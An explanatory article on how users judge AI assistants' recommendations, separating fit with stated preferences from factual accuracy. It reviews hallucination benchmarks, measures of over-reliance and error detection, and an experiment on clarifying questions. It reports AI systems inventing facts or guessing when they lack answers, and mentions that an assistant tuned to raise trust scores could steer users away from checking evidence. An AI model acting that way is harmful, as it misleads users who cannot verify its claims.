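# How users judge AI recommendations: agreement with stated preferences versus factual accuracy

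## What a user can and cannot check in a recommendation

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini which laptop to buy, how to spend a week in Portugal or where to put some savings. To decide whether to follow a recommendation, they can ask whether it matches what they said they wanted and whether its claims are true. Most people can judge the match on their own, but they usually know less about the subject than they would like and can seldom verify the claims without help.

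Suppose a cyclist asks an assistant for earbuds to wear while riding. She says that they must charge by USB-C and that the shop must accept returns after the box is opened. Earbuds for cycling are her *stated preference*, meaning what she tells the assistant she wants. The USB-C port and the returns policy are *constraints*, meaning requirements that a recommendation must meet.

| | What the cyclist reads | How things stand |
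|---|---|---|
| Fits and true | Charges by USB-C; the shop refunds opened pairs for 30 days | Both claims are true |
| Fits, but rests on a false fact | Charges by USB-C; the shop refunds opened pairs for 30 days | The port is USB-C, but the shop refuses opened earbuds |
| True, but breaks a constraint | Charges by Micro-USB; the shop refunds opened pairs for 30 days | Both claims are true |
| Wrong on both counts | Charges by Micro-USB; the shop refunds opened pairs for 30 days | The port is Micro-USB, and the shop refuses opened earbuds |

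*Fit* is how well a recommendation matches the user's stated preferences and constraints. *Factual accuracy* is whether its claims about the world are true. Because the two USB-C answers are identical, as are the two Micro-USB answers, a user who reads all four carefully can tell which ones fit better but not which ones are accurate.

Suppose the assistant gets the returns policy wrong in one of every ten answers, regardless of the port. The cyclist correctly rejects every Micro-USB answer, but one in ten of the answers she keeps still gets the policy wrong.

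### Why the two checks differ

The cyclist can check whether the recommendation matches her preferences as she reads it, because she knows best what she wants. To check the returns policy, she has to leave the conversation, find the shop's terms and work out whether earbuds fall under a hygiene exception. That takes time, which she may reasonably feel she was using an assistant to save.

The answer with the false returns policy has a further oddity, which is that the earbuds do not really meet her constraint. They fit only as described. What she wants to know is whether the product matches her wishes, but what she can compare from her chair is the description and her wishes. The two comparisons give the same result when the description is true and can come apart when it is false. Her judgement of fit is thus only as good as the facts under it, at least for constraints that concern the world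 outside her head. (A false claim about something she never asked for, such as the weight of the case, would leave the fit intact.)

### Before purchase, in use, or never

Even with an outside source, a user cannot check everything at the same time. Economists sort the qualities of products by when a buyer can learn them. Phillip Nelson distinguished in 1970, and again in 1974, between "search qualities", which a consumer can determine by inspection before purchase, and "experience qualities", which a consumer can determine only afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as the standard search good and wine as the standard experience good. It also includes a category of ordinary goods, such as petrol, whose characteristics everyone already knows.

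Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added "credence" qualities, which the buyer cannot judge even after buying. Car repair is a common example, because the owner often cannot tell whether the car needed the new part, even when it runs again. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that the customer still worries about such work after paying the bill.

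A single product usually has qualities of all three sorts, so it makes sense to apply the scheme to attributes, as *The Effect of Attribute Qualities on Consumer Decision Making* (1991) did in a study of how consumers look for information. For the earbuds:

- The port is a search quality. So is the returns policy, for anyone who opens the shop's terms.
- Comfort on a two-hour ride is an experience quality, and so is wind noise.
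- Whether this was the best pair for her among the hundreds on sale is close to a credence quality. She will never try the others.

The returns constraint matters because it protects the buyer against problems she cannot check for before buying. If she can return an opened pair, she can test its comfort at little risk. A false claim about returns therefore harms her more than a false claim about the colour of the case, and she discovers it only when she has already opened an uncomfortable pair and tries to send it back.

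Relying on an assistant also changes when users check a recommendation in practice. A cyclist could inspect the port and the policy herself, but if she takes the assistant's word for them, she will learn about them only in use, as she would with wine. Other kinds of advice are harder to check from the start. A saver who follows a suggestion about a pension fund sees the return decades later, and even then cannot easily separate the effect of good advice from that of a good market.

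### Taste, fact and interest

For some parts of a recommendation, fit with the user's preferences is the right standard. If the cyclist prefers green earbuds to black ones, or dislikes anything that hooks over the ear, no further fact could show her to be mistaken. An assistant that overrode her on colour would be giving worse advice.

The shop set its returns policy without consulting the user, so an answer's agreement with her wishes is no evidence that it is right about the policy. A claim is evidence to the extent that it would appear more often if it were true than if it were false. If her request is what leads an assistant to say that the shop takes back opened pairs, the assistant would say so equally often whether or not that were true, and she should believe it no more after reading the answer than before. If the assistant looked the policy up, its answer is real evidence because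 of that lookup, and would be just as strong if the policy were not what she wanted.

Many requests mix preferences with questions of fact. Whether earbuds are "comfortable" depends partly on the user's taste and partly on the shape of her ears. A request for earbuds that are "good for cycling" is phrased as a preference but includes the factual question of whether a rider can hear traffic while wearing them.

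A recommendation can fit a user's stated preferences and be factually accurate without being *suitable*, meaning that it serves her real interests. Suppose a user who rides in traffic asks for the headphones with the strongest noise cancelling on the market, and the assistant finds them and describes them correctly. The recommendation fits her request and every claim in it is true, but the headphones would keep her from hearing the cars around her. She can't judge suitability by consulting her wishes, because they may not match her interests, and she can't judge it from a specification sheet alone.

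People's opinion of an assistant is also distinct from how they use its advice. *Trust* is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *Reliance* is acting on the advice. The cyclist might rate the assistant low on trustworthiness and still buy the earbuds because she is in a hurry, or rate it high and still check the shop's terms. Taking a recommendation unchanged is *acceptance*. Researchers cannot use a trust questionnaire to detect *over-reliance*, which is accepting wrong advice, or *under-reliance*, which is rejecting right advice.

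### How often assistants fail in each way

Few tests score the same answer separately for accuracy and for meeting the user's needs. The fullest recent one, *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers travel. It gave 15 AI models 800 trip requests and tools for searching an invented database of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars in 375 cities. Because the researchers built the database, a program with fixed rules could check whether a hotel existed, whether the traveller could get from one place to the next in time, and whether the total stayed within budget.

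The best model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which has since had several successors. Its output was free of hallucination (invented or false information) on 94.9% of tasks, but it met all of the traveller's needs on only 50.7%. It produced a plan with no faults for 46.2% of the 533 requests that had a solution, compared with 6.6% for the median model.

Qi and colleagues counted *unstated* needs as well as stated ones. They tied each of 13 types of traveller, such as people with children or disabled travellers, to facilities that the bookings should offer but the request did not list. GPT-5.6 failed this requirement on 53.7% of the tasks where it applied, while passing every other requirement at least 86.7% of the time. Most of the shortfall is therefore nearer to suitability than to fit, so the results don't support the conclusion that assistants get their facts right and ignore what people ask for.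 A model like this would probably respect the cyclist's USB-C constraint but might well miss that a person riding on the road needs to hear traffic.

For the 94.9% figure, a plan passed if every flight, hotel, attraction and car in it matched a record in the database. This is a strict test for invented items, since one made-up hotel failed the whole plan, but it is narrower than factual accuracy. A plan could pass with a real hotel and a wrong account of its cancellation terms, an error similar to the false returns policy.

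Sometimes no option meets a user's request, and the assistant should say so. Qi and colleagues made 267 of the trip requests impossible to satisfy, for instance by setting the budget below the cheapest price, and the model had to refuse and give the correct reason. GPT-5.6 did so 97.0% of the time and Qwen3-Next-80B did so 23.2% of the time, so a user who makes an impossible request to a weaker assistant is unlikely to get a correct refusal.

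Across the 15 models with TREK scores, those that met more needs also invented less, and the correlation between the two published scores is about 0.86. Good fit may therefore be some evidence of accuracy, perhaps because an assistant that handles a request carefully is careful with facts too. That is a reason to prefer one assistant to another, but the cyclist can't use it to check a particular sentence about a particular shop. The pattern also has large exceptions. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 94.6% on truthfulness, within a point of GPT-5.6, but met all needs on only 30.2% of tasks.

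Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, had annotators read 800 real exchanges from April to August 2023 and found faults in 251 of them. Here, by contrast, more replies conflicted with the facts (157) than with what the user had asked (85). The models of 2023 are long out of date and the annotators agreed only moderately, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but still struggles to work out what the user wanted, though this is one commentator's opinion and not a measured rate.

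Models that answer from memory do much worse than the models in TREK, which could look things up, and their results vary far more. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that also measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. The test originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It measures guessing with a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals.

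In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

People easily misread these figures as the share of all answers that are false. The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, also gives each model's accuracy and its net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones. Readers can calculate the rest from the published figures, to within a point or two because of rounding.

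| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has the most knowledge, but it guesses more than half the time when it lacks the answer. About 13% of its answers on this test are wrong, excluding partial answers and refusals, compared with about 7% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. Argon's caution means it fully answers fewer than half of the questions. The test is deliberately hard, and none of these figures measures the error rate in shopping advice.

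Access to a source seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) compared two OpenAI models in September, the older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a hallucination rate of 92% on recall. With a database to search, GPT-5.6 produced travel plans of which about 95% contained nothing invented. The comparison is rough, because the two tests measure different things and the model versions may not be identical. It still suggests that the cyclist should first check the shop's current terms for opened boxes, which the model probably hasn't memorized, unlike the port on a popular pair of earbuds. The cyclist can't tell from the wording of the sentence about 30 days whether the assistant looked up the terms or guessed.

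## How over-reliance and error detection are measured

To find out whether people catch a false claim like the one about opened earbuds, researchers show them advice that the researchers know is right or wrong. Often they include a *planted error*, a mistake added to see who finds it. In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer, which can be the same as the first. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system because the participant decides and the AI only advises. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used a version of this design.

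Studies record participants' answers before showing them the AI's advice because a final answer that matches the advice is ambiguous. The participant may have followed the AI or may have thought the same all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, add that the difference matters ethically. A doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis because of an AI's advice is in a different ethical position from one who would have been wrong anyway.

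Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini) codes each pattern as three digits, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

| Code | First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Judged by advice and final answer | Judged by change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out |
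| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out |
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out |

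The last column follows Schemmer and colleagues, who leave out the four patterns in which the AI confirms the first answer. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the older reading and ten that used this one. The remaining two used a scheme that labels all eight patterns and calls 011 "beneficial over-reliance", a term that can confuse readers who take over-reliance to mean accepting wrong advice.

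Asking people for a first answer has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may cling to that answer, and that many real decisions involve no independent first judgement. The cyclist, for example, asked for advice because she had no pair of earbuds in mind. Measures that need a first answer therefore apply only imperfectly to shopping advice.

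### The rates and their denominators

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all answers |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice |
| Under-reliance rate | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice |
| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Cases of 011 ÷ (cases of 011 + cases of 010) |
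| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Cases of 101 ÷ (cases of 101 + cases of 100) |

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to collect but the least informative, because it doesn't measure whether the advice was good. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues studied 330 clinicians making over 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely between settings.

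*Weight of advice* measures how far people move their numerical estimates towards the advice they receive. If a traveller guesses that a hotel costs €100 a night, the assistant says €140 and the traveller settles on €130, the weight is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A weight of zero means that the traveller ignored the advice, and one means that they adopted it fully. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula in this form, but the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review inverts the fraction. Like agreement, weight of advice does not measure whether the €140 was correct.

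RAIR measures how often users switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. RSR measures how often they keep their own answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. Either figure alone can mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples produced higher RAIR than explanations that listed features, but lower RSR than no explanation at all. Reporting only RAIR would have hidden that drawback.

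Measures of reliance depend on which cases are in the denominator. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. It correctly contradicted the person's first answer in 21% of cases and wrongly contradicted it in 13%. RAIR, the share of right opposing advice that people adopted, was 0.34. RSR, the share of wrong opposing advice that they rejected, was 0.80.

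How high was over-reliance? Assume, as Berger and colleagues do in their own model, that nobody abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed. Then:

- As a share of wrong advice that contradicted the user, it was 20%.
- As a share of all wrong advice, including advice that matched the user's own mistake, it was about 55%.
- As a share of all disagreements, the denominator in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, it was about 8%.

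Both figures describe the same people making the same decisions. The 20% figure measures how often the AI talks people into errors. The 55% figure is closer to measuring how often a false claim goes undetected, which is the cyclist's problem, because a buyer who already believed that the shop took back opened earbuds is no better off than one the AI persuaded.

Composite scores are even harder to compare. Cabitza and colleagues pooled six studies of more than 300 medical professionals and reported "appropriate reliance" of 28%. That is low, but when correct advice confirms a clinician's correct answer, their formula counts it as appropriate reliance only if the clinician's confidence then rises, so a doctor who was correct and already fully confident is scored as a failure.

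### Discrimination and threshold

A user who rejects all advice has an over-reliance rate of zero, so the rate is a flawed measure on its own. Yet of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Signal detection theory addresses this problem by measuring both *discrimination* (how well the user tells right advice from wrong) and the *acceptance threshold* (how readily the user accepts advice, right or wrong).

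The theory supposes that each recommendation leaves the user with some impression of how sound it is. Right advice tends to seem sounder than wrong advice, but the two overlap, and the user accepts whatever seems sounder than a personal cut-off. Let H be the share of right advice that the user accepts and F the share of wrong advice that the user accepts. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. Then:

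d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make on the user. When d′ is zero, the user cannot tell right advice from wrong. The threshold, c, is negative for a user who leans towards accepting advice and positive for one who leans towards rejecting it.

Suppose three users each see 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right.

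| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 80 | 72 | 78 | 65 |
| Wrong advice accepted, of 20 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% | 69% |
| Over-reliance rate | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 2.5% | 19% |
| d′ | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| c | −1.3 | −1.1 | 0 |
| Correct calls, of 100 | 74 | 86 | 81 |

A and B both accept nine in ten of the assistant's recommendations, but A does so regardless of their quality. A would make more correct calls (80) by accepting every recommendation.

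A warning label that made User B behave like User C would cut over-reliance from 60% to 20%, but it would not make B better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. User C is more suspicious of recommendations in general and makes fewer correct calls overall. With these numbers, the change is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

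*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule for someone checking AI output. The checker should reject a statement when the evidence is at least β* times likelier if the statement is false than if it is true, where

β* = (share true ÷ share false) × (stakes when true ÷ stakes when false).

The stakes are the value of a correct judgment plus the loss from a mistaken one. When 80 of 100 statements are true and the stakes are equal, the optimal threshold β* is 4, so mild doubt is not enough reason to reject a statement. If missing an error matters four times as much as rejecting a true statement, β* falls to 1. A threshold that is sensible for a cheap purchase can therefore be dangerously lenient for a pension.

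It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and credit people with better judgement when they have only become more accepting. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when the AI is usually right, accuracy can rise simply because people accept more of its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people had learned to tell them apart.

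The choice of denominator also matters here. Berger and colleagues count H and F only where the person and the AI initially disagree. Their pooled rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which describes people who are hard to persuade. If H and F cover all the advice, the same data give a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about −0.5, which describes people who accept advice readily. Both descriptions are accurate because people seldom change their minds, but much of the advice they see already agrees with them.

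"Hit" also means different things in different papers. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles in which a hit meant spotting a theme that was really there. Recommendations from an AI did not significantly change accuracy or d′, but people needed less evidence before they reported a theme. The study shows that the mix of errors can change while accuracy stays the same, though the threshold it measured applies to the puzzle and not to the AI's advice. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a hit is a caught error, so a positive c means reluctance to reject, the opposite of what it means in the table of users A, B and C.

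A more practical problem is that experiments with planted errors tend to contain few of them. A participant who sees one error either accepts it or doesn't, so F is 0 or 1 and z is infinite. The standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors accepted and 1 to the number shown, which makes F either 0.25 or 0.75. Accepting rather than rejecting that one error then changes the participant's d′ by about 1.35, most of the difference between users A and B. With so few errors, d′ is worth calculating only for a group.

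### Does "appropriate reliance" make sense?

Most researchers in this area define appropriate reliance as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition has no proper statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions. For example, when a person with AI help does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the natural conclusion is that the person should have followed the AI more. Yet researchers applying the usual definition often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, and so diagnose over-reliance.

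Guo and colleagues object that the usual definition of over-reliance merges two tasks. The user has to judge how likely the AI is to be right in this case, and then choose sensibly given that judgement. If someone follows an adviser that has been right 95% of the time and the advice turns out to be wrong, the definition counts this as over-reliance, even though following the advice was reasonable.

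Guo and colleagues' replacement starts from the *reliance level*, the probability that the user follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare it with that of an ideal user, who sees the same information, draws the correct conclusions from it and picks the answer with the better expected payoff. A person over-relies if their level is above the ideal user's and under-relies if it is below. They then divide the shortfall in payoff into *reliance loss*, from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, from following it in the wrong cases.

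In an invented example, a shopper and an assistant disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. Sixty are about technical specifications, and the assistant is right on 90% of them. The other 40 are about local shops the shopper knows well, and the assistant is right on 30% of them.

1. The ideal user follows the assistant on specifications and ignores it on shops, and expects 54 + 28 = 82 correct answers.
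2. Always following the assistant would give 66 and never following it would give 34. The better of these is the baseline, so good judgement can add at most 16.
3. The actual shopper follows the assistant on 50 of the specification questions and 30 of the shop questions, and expects 62.
4. The best possible score for someone who follows the assistant 80 times is 74.

The shopper falls 20 short of the ideal. Eight of those come from following the assistant 80 times instead of 60 (82 − 74), and 12 come from following it on the wrong occasions (74 − 62). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the possible gain, which gives 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 and 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75. These add up to more than 1, so the shopper would have done better by always following the assistant.

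Reanalysing three published experiments this way sometimes changed the diagnosis. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but this barely hurt their performance. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss. In another experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user could barely have improved on it, so the experiment had little chance of showing people and AI doing better together.

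The method can overestimate how well its ideal user would perform. If every case is a different piece of text, the data contain too few repetitions to show how often the AI is right in similar cases, and the calculation in effect assumes the ideal user already knows the answers. Guo and colleagues use this generous estimate for their main results, and report that a more cautious one supports the same conclusions. The direction of their findings is therefore more certain than the exact size of the losses. The method also requires someone to choose a payoff for every outcome.

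*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes a similar criticism on different grounds, distinguishing reliance graded by its outcome from reliance graded by the user's strategy. It gives a hypothetical example of two people who sort images into 1,000 categories and can tell perfectly when the AI is right. Their reliance is close to flawless by the usual definition, but one gets 82% of the images right and the other 55%. The difference must come from what each does after rejecting a wrong answer. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, but a shopper who rejects a bad laptop still has hundreds to choose from and may pick a worse one.

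### When a rejection may be a matter of taste

Nearly all of these measures assume that the advice is either right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers developed them mostly on classification tasks with fixed answers, and that work on generative AI, where there is often no fixed answer, has barely begun. Among their 22 studies, the tasks closest to everyday recommendations were trip planning and choosing exercises. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may also have no single correct answer.

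A recommendation of earbuds involves both factual accuracy and preference. Its claim about the returns policy is true or false, but a cyclist may turn the earbuds down because she dislikes the colour. If the claim is also false, an experimenter who looks only at her choice will credit her with catching an error she never noticed. If she does notice the error but buys the earbuds anyway because she never returns anything, the experimenter will wrongly conclude that she missed it.

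Random assignment helps separate rejections caused by an error from those that would have happened anyway. Suppose 100 shoppers see an accurate recommendation and another 100 see the same one with a false returns policy. If 30 reject the accurate version and 40 reject the false one, the error accounts for about 10 rejections, so reporting that 40% of people caught it would greatly overstate detection. The comparison only works if the two versions fit the shoppers' preferences equally well. This takes particular care in experiments where the assistant first asks about those preferences, since the questions may change both what people want and what they check.

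Even with a clean comparison, researchers cannot tell which shoppers noticed the error, or which of those bought anyway. To find out, they have to ask for a written reason with each choice or let people mark whatever they think is false. They can also track what people do with the text. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an earlier study that recorded whether users copied, added to, edited or corrected what the AI had written. Recording these actions suits a travel plan better than recording a yes or no, because a traveller can correct one museum's opening hours and keep the other nine stops.

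### Asking people afterwards

A simpler approach is to ask participants at the end, "Did you notice that the returns policy was wrong?", but this tells them there was an error. Some will say yes because the error now seems obvious or because they don't want to look careless, and others will have noticed it and forgotten. It is better for the experimenter to ask people to name anything that was wrong before revealing whether anything was, and to ask the same question of those who saw the accurate version. If 30% of that group also report a mistake, a 50% rate in the other group is much weaker evidence that people detected the error.

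Questions asked during the task probably overstate how many errors people catch in ordinary use, because someone told to look for errors reads more carefully than someone shopping for earbuds. Unprompted behaviour best shows how many false claims lead to a purchase, while specific reports of the error are the best measure of how many people noticed it. A careful study would record the choice before asking for the report.

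Trust questionnaires can't replace measures of over-reliance or error detection. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, which accounts for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

Even if questionnaire scores correlated perfectly with how often users followed advice, they would not show whether that advice was right. Users A and B each followed it 90 times and could have given identical answers. Raees and Papangelis warn that people can express high trust in a system because it aligns with them, with no sign that they are relying on it appropriately. This is a problem for any study of recommendations tailored to the user's wishes. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants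 who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the AI, while those who relied on its explanations reported more. A company that tuned its assistant to raise such scores could end up favouring whatever keeps people from looking at the evidence.

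## How being asked about preferences changes what users check

People rarely tell an assistant everything it needs to know. A cyclist might ask for earbuds without saying whether she would rather wait for free delivery or pay extra to get them today. The assistant can guess, or it can ask a *clarifying question*, which is a question about the user's preferences asked before answering.

Users tend to like being asked clarifying questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people in the United States asked two versions of an assistant their own health questions. One version included a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies and the other in 8%. Participants found the first version more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. The two versions also had different layouts, so the ratings don't reflect the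 questions alone. The study did not test whether participants would notice a wrong answer.

Being asked could also affect that, plausibly in either direction. Thinking about delivery might make the cyclist more alert to the seller's other terms, or it might make her feel she had already dealt with the seller.

### An experiment with planted violations

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 people online and gave each person three of six everyday decisions: choosing earbuds for cycling, fitting a smart lock, planning a night in New York, finding a flat in Chicago, buying a car and booking a dinner for six friends. Half the participants received an answer straight away, and the other half answered two clarifying questions first.

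Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a constraint with a preference that the request didn't specify. One part of the earbuds decision was the choice of seller. Under the brief, the seller had to take back opened earbuds for at least 30 days, and the matching question was whether the participant would rather have free delivery or get the earbuds the same day.

The assistant asked about two of the three parts, and its answer followed the participant's choices. For the third part, and for all three parts in the group that got no questions, the software picked one of the two options at random. The researchers had prepared every paragraph in advance, so answers were about 200 words long in both groups.

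Each participant saw one answer that met all the constraints and two that each broke one. The violations never conflicted with the preference the participant had just given. For example, someone who wanted free delivery might read a recommendation for a shop that delivered free but accepted returns of opened earbuds for only 15 days. The recommendation stated the shop's terms correctly, so the participant only had to compare the 15 days with the 30 required by the brief, which the chat screen showed beside the answer. Participants needed a little arithmetic to spot some violations, such as a $339 hotel room with a mandatory $45 fee when the limit was $360.

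Participants then either accepted the answer or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant. The instructions told them to compare each answer with the stated requirements but did not mention errors. That reminder probably made them more careful than ordinary shoppers. However, they did not have to live with the lock or pay for the hotel, and the researchers set the constraints, whereas people probably check a budget more closely when it is their own.

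### Shorter reading and more acceptance

In the results below, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the questions had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

| | No questions | Two questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | 0.003 |
| Right answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
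| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Answers for which the participant opened a source | 46% | 37% | 0.22 |
| Wrong answers where the participant's request named the violation | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Wrong answers where the participant later reported having noticed the violation | 50% | 40% | 0.075 |
| "The assistant understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 0.020 |
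| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.009 |
| Trust in the assistant (three questions) | No significant difference | No significant difference | 0.14 or more |

People who had answered questions about their preferences read faster and accepted more answers, both right and wrong. The evidence that they overlooked more violations is weaker. They were less likely to name the violation or to say afterwards that they had noticed it, but neither difference was significant. With 180 wrong answers in each group, a real drop of eight points could easily fail to reach significance, so the result does not show that error detection stayed the same.

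The shorter review time does not prove careless reading either. Zheng and colleagues measured it from when the answer arrived, so it excluded the time participants spent on the questions. Someone who has just weighed free delivery against same-day delivery has less to think about when the answer comes. Review time also fell when there were no errors to find, from 75.5 to 53.3 seconds.

Acceptance rose, but trust did not differ significantly. Yet 81% of the people who were asked questions agreed that being asked had made them trust the final answer more. Both findings could be true if people became more willing to believe a particular answer without changing their general opinion of the assistant. The 81% figure is weaker evidence because it relies on people explaining their own reactions and has no comparison group.

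In the group that was asked questions, the results depended on where the violation was. The first row shows the figures for the group that got none, for comparison.

| Where the violation was | Violating paragraph accepted | Violation named | Later reported noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions asked at all | 57% | 38% | 50% |
| In the part the assistant had not asked about | 59% | 37% | 43% |
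| In a part the assistant had asked about | 72% | 23% | 37% |

The difference in acceptance (59% versus 72%) was significant (p = 0.037), as was the difference in naming the violation (37% versus 23%, p = 0.019). The difference in later reports of noticing was not significant. Each of the lower two rows covers 90 answers, so the difference in acceptance amounts to about a dozen answers.

Nearly all the extra acceptance of violations was in the parts the assistant had asked about. In the other parts, people accepted violations about as often as those who got no questions. For the earbuds, this would mean that a question about delivery made people more likely to miss the same seller's short returns window, but not more likely to miss a Micro-USB port. Zheng and colleagues tested the difference between parts the assistant had asked about and parts it had not within the group that got questions.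 The overall rise in accepted violating paragraphs, from 57% without questions to 66% with them, was not significant (p = 0.12).

Participants accepted the violating paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the specific problem. They might have decided that 15 days was long enough for a return, or they might have been mistaken about having noticed, since the researchers explained each violation before asking. Those who said they had only suspected something accepted the paragraph 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%).

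### A lower threshold with similar discrimination

The acceptance rates for whole answers can be converted into the measures of discrimination (d′) and acceptance threshold (c) from signal detection theory.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 39% | 52% |
| d′ | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| c | 0 | −0.38 |

Discrimination barely moved. The threshold fell from neutral to a clear lean towards acceptance.

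These rates pool all participants' answers, and each participant saw only one right answer. A rough calculation that treats every answer as independent puts the change in d′ between a fall of about 0.4 and a rise of about 0.6. A moderate loss in participants' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is therefore still possible.

People whom the assistant had asked questions accepted 60% of wrong answers when the violation was in a part it had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. If we use the same 76% acceptance rate for right answers in both cases, d′ is about 0.45 in the first and 0.88 in the second. Discrimination may therefore have fallen slightly for the parts the assistant had asked about and risen for the others, but with so few answers these figures are even less certain than the overall ones.

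Some rejections also had nothing to do with errors. In the group without questions, participants rejected 39% of the answers that met every constraint. Many of those answers would have clashed with their tastes, since the software had picked the options at random. Participants asked for something more to their liking in 19% of cases without questions and 11% with them, a significant drop. In signal detection theory, this counts as a lower threshold for accepting answers, but people may have had less to object to because the questions led to answers that suited them better.

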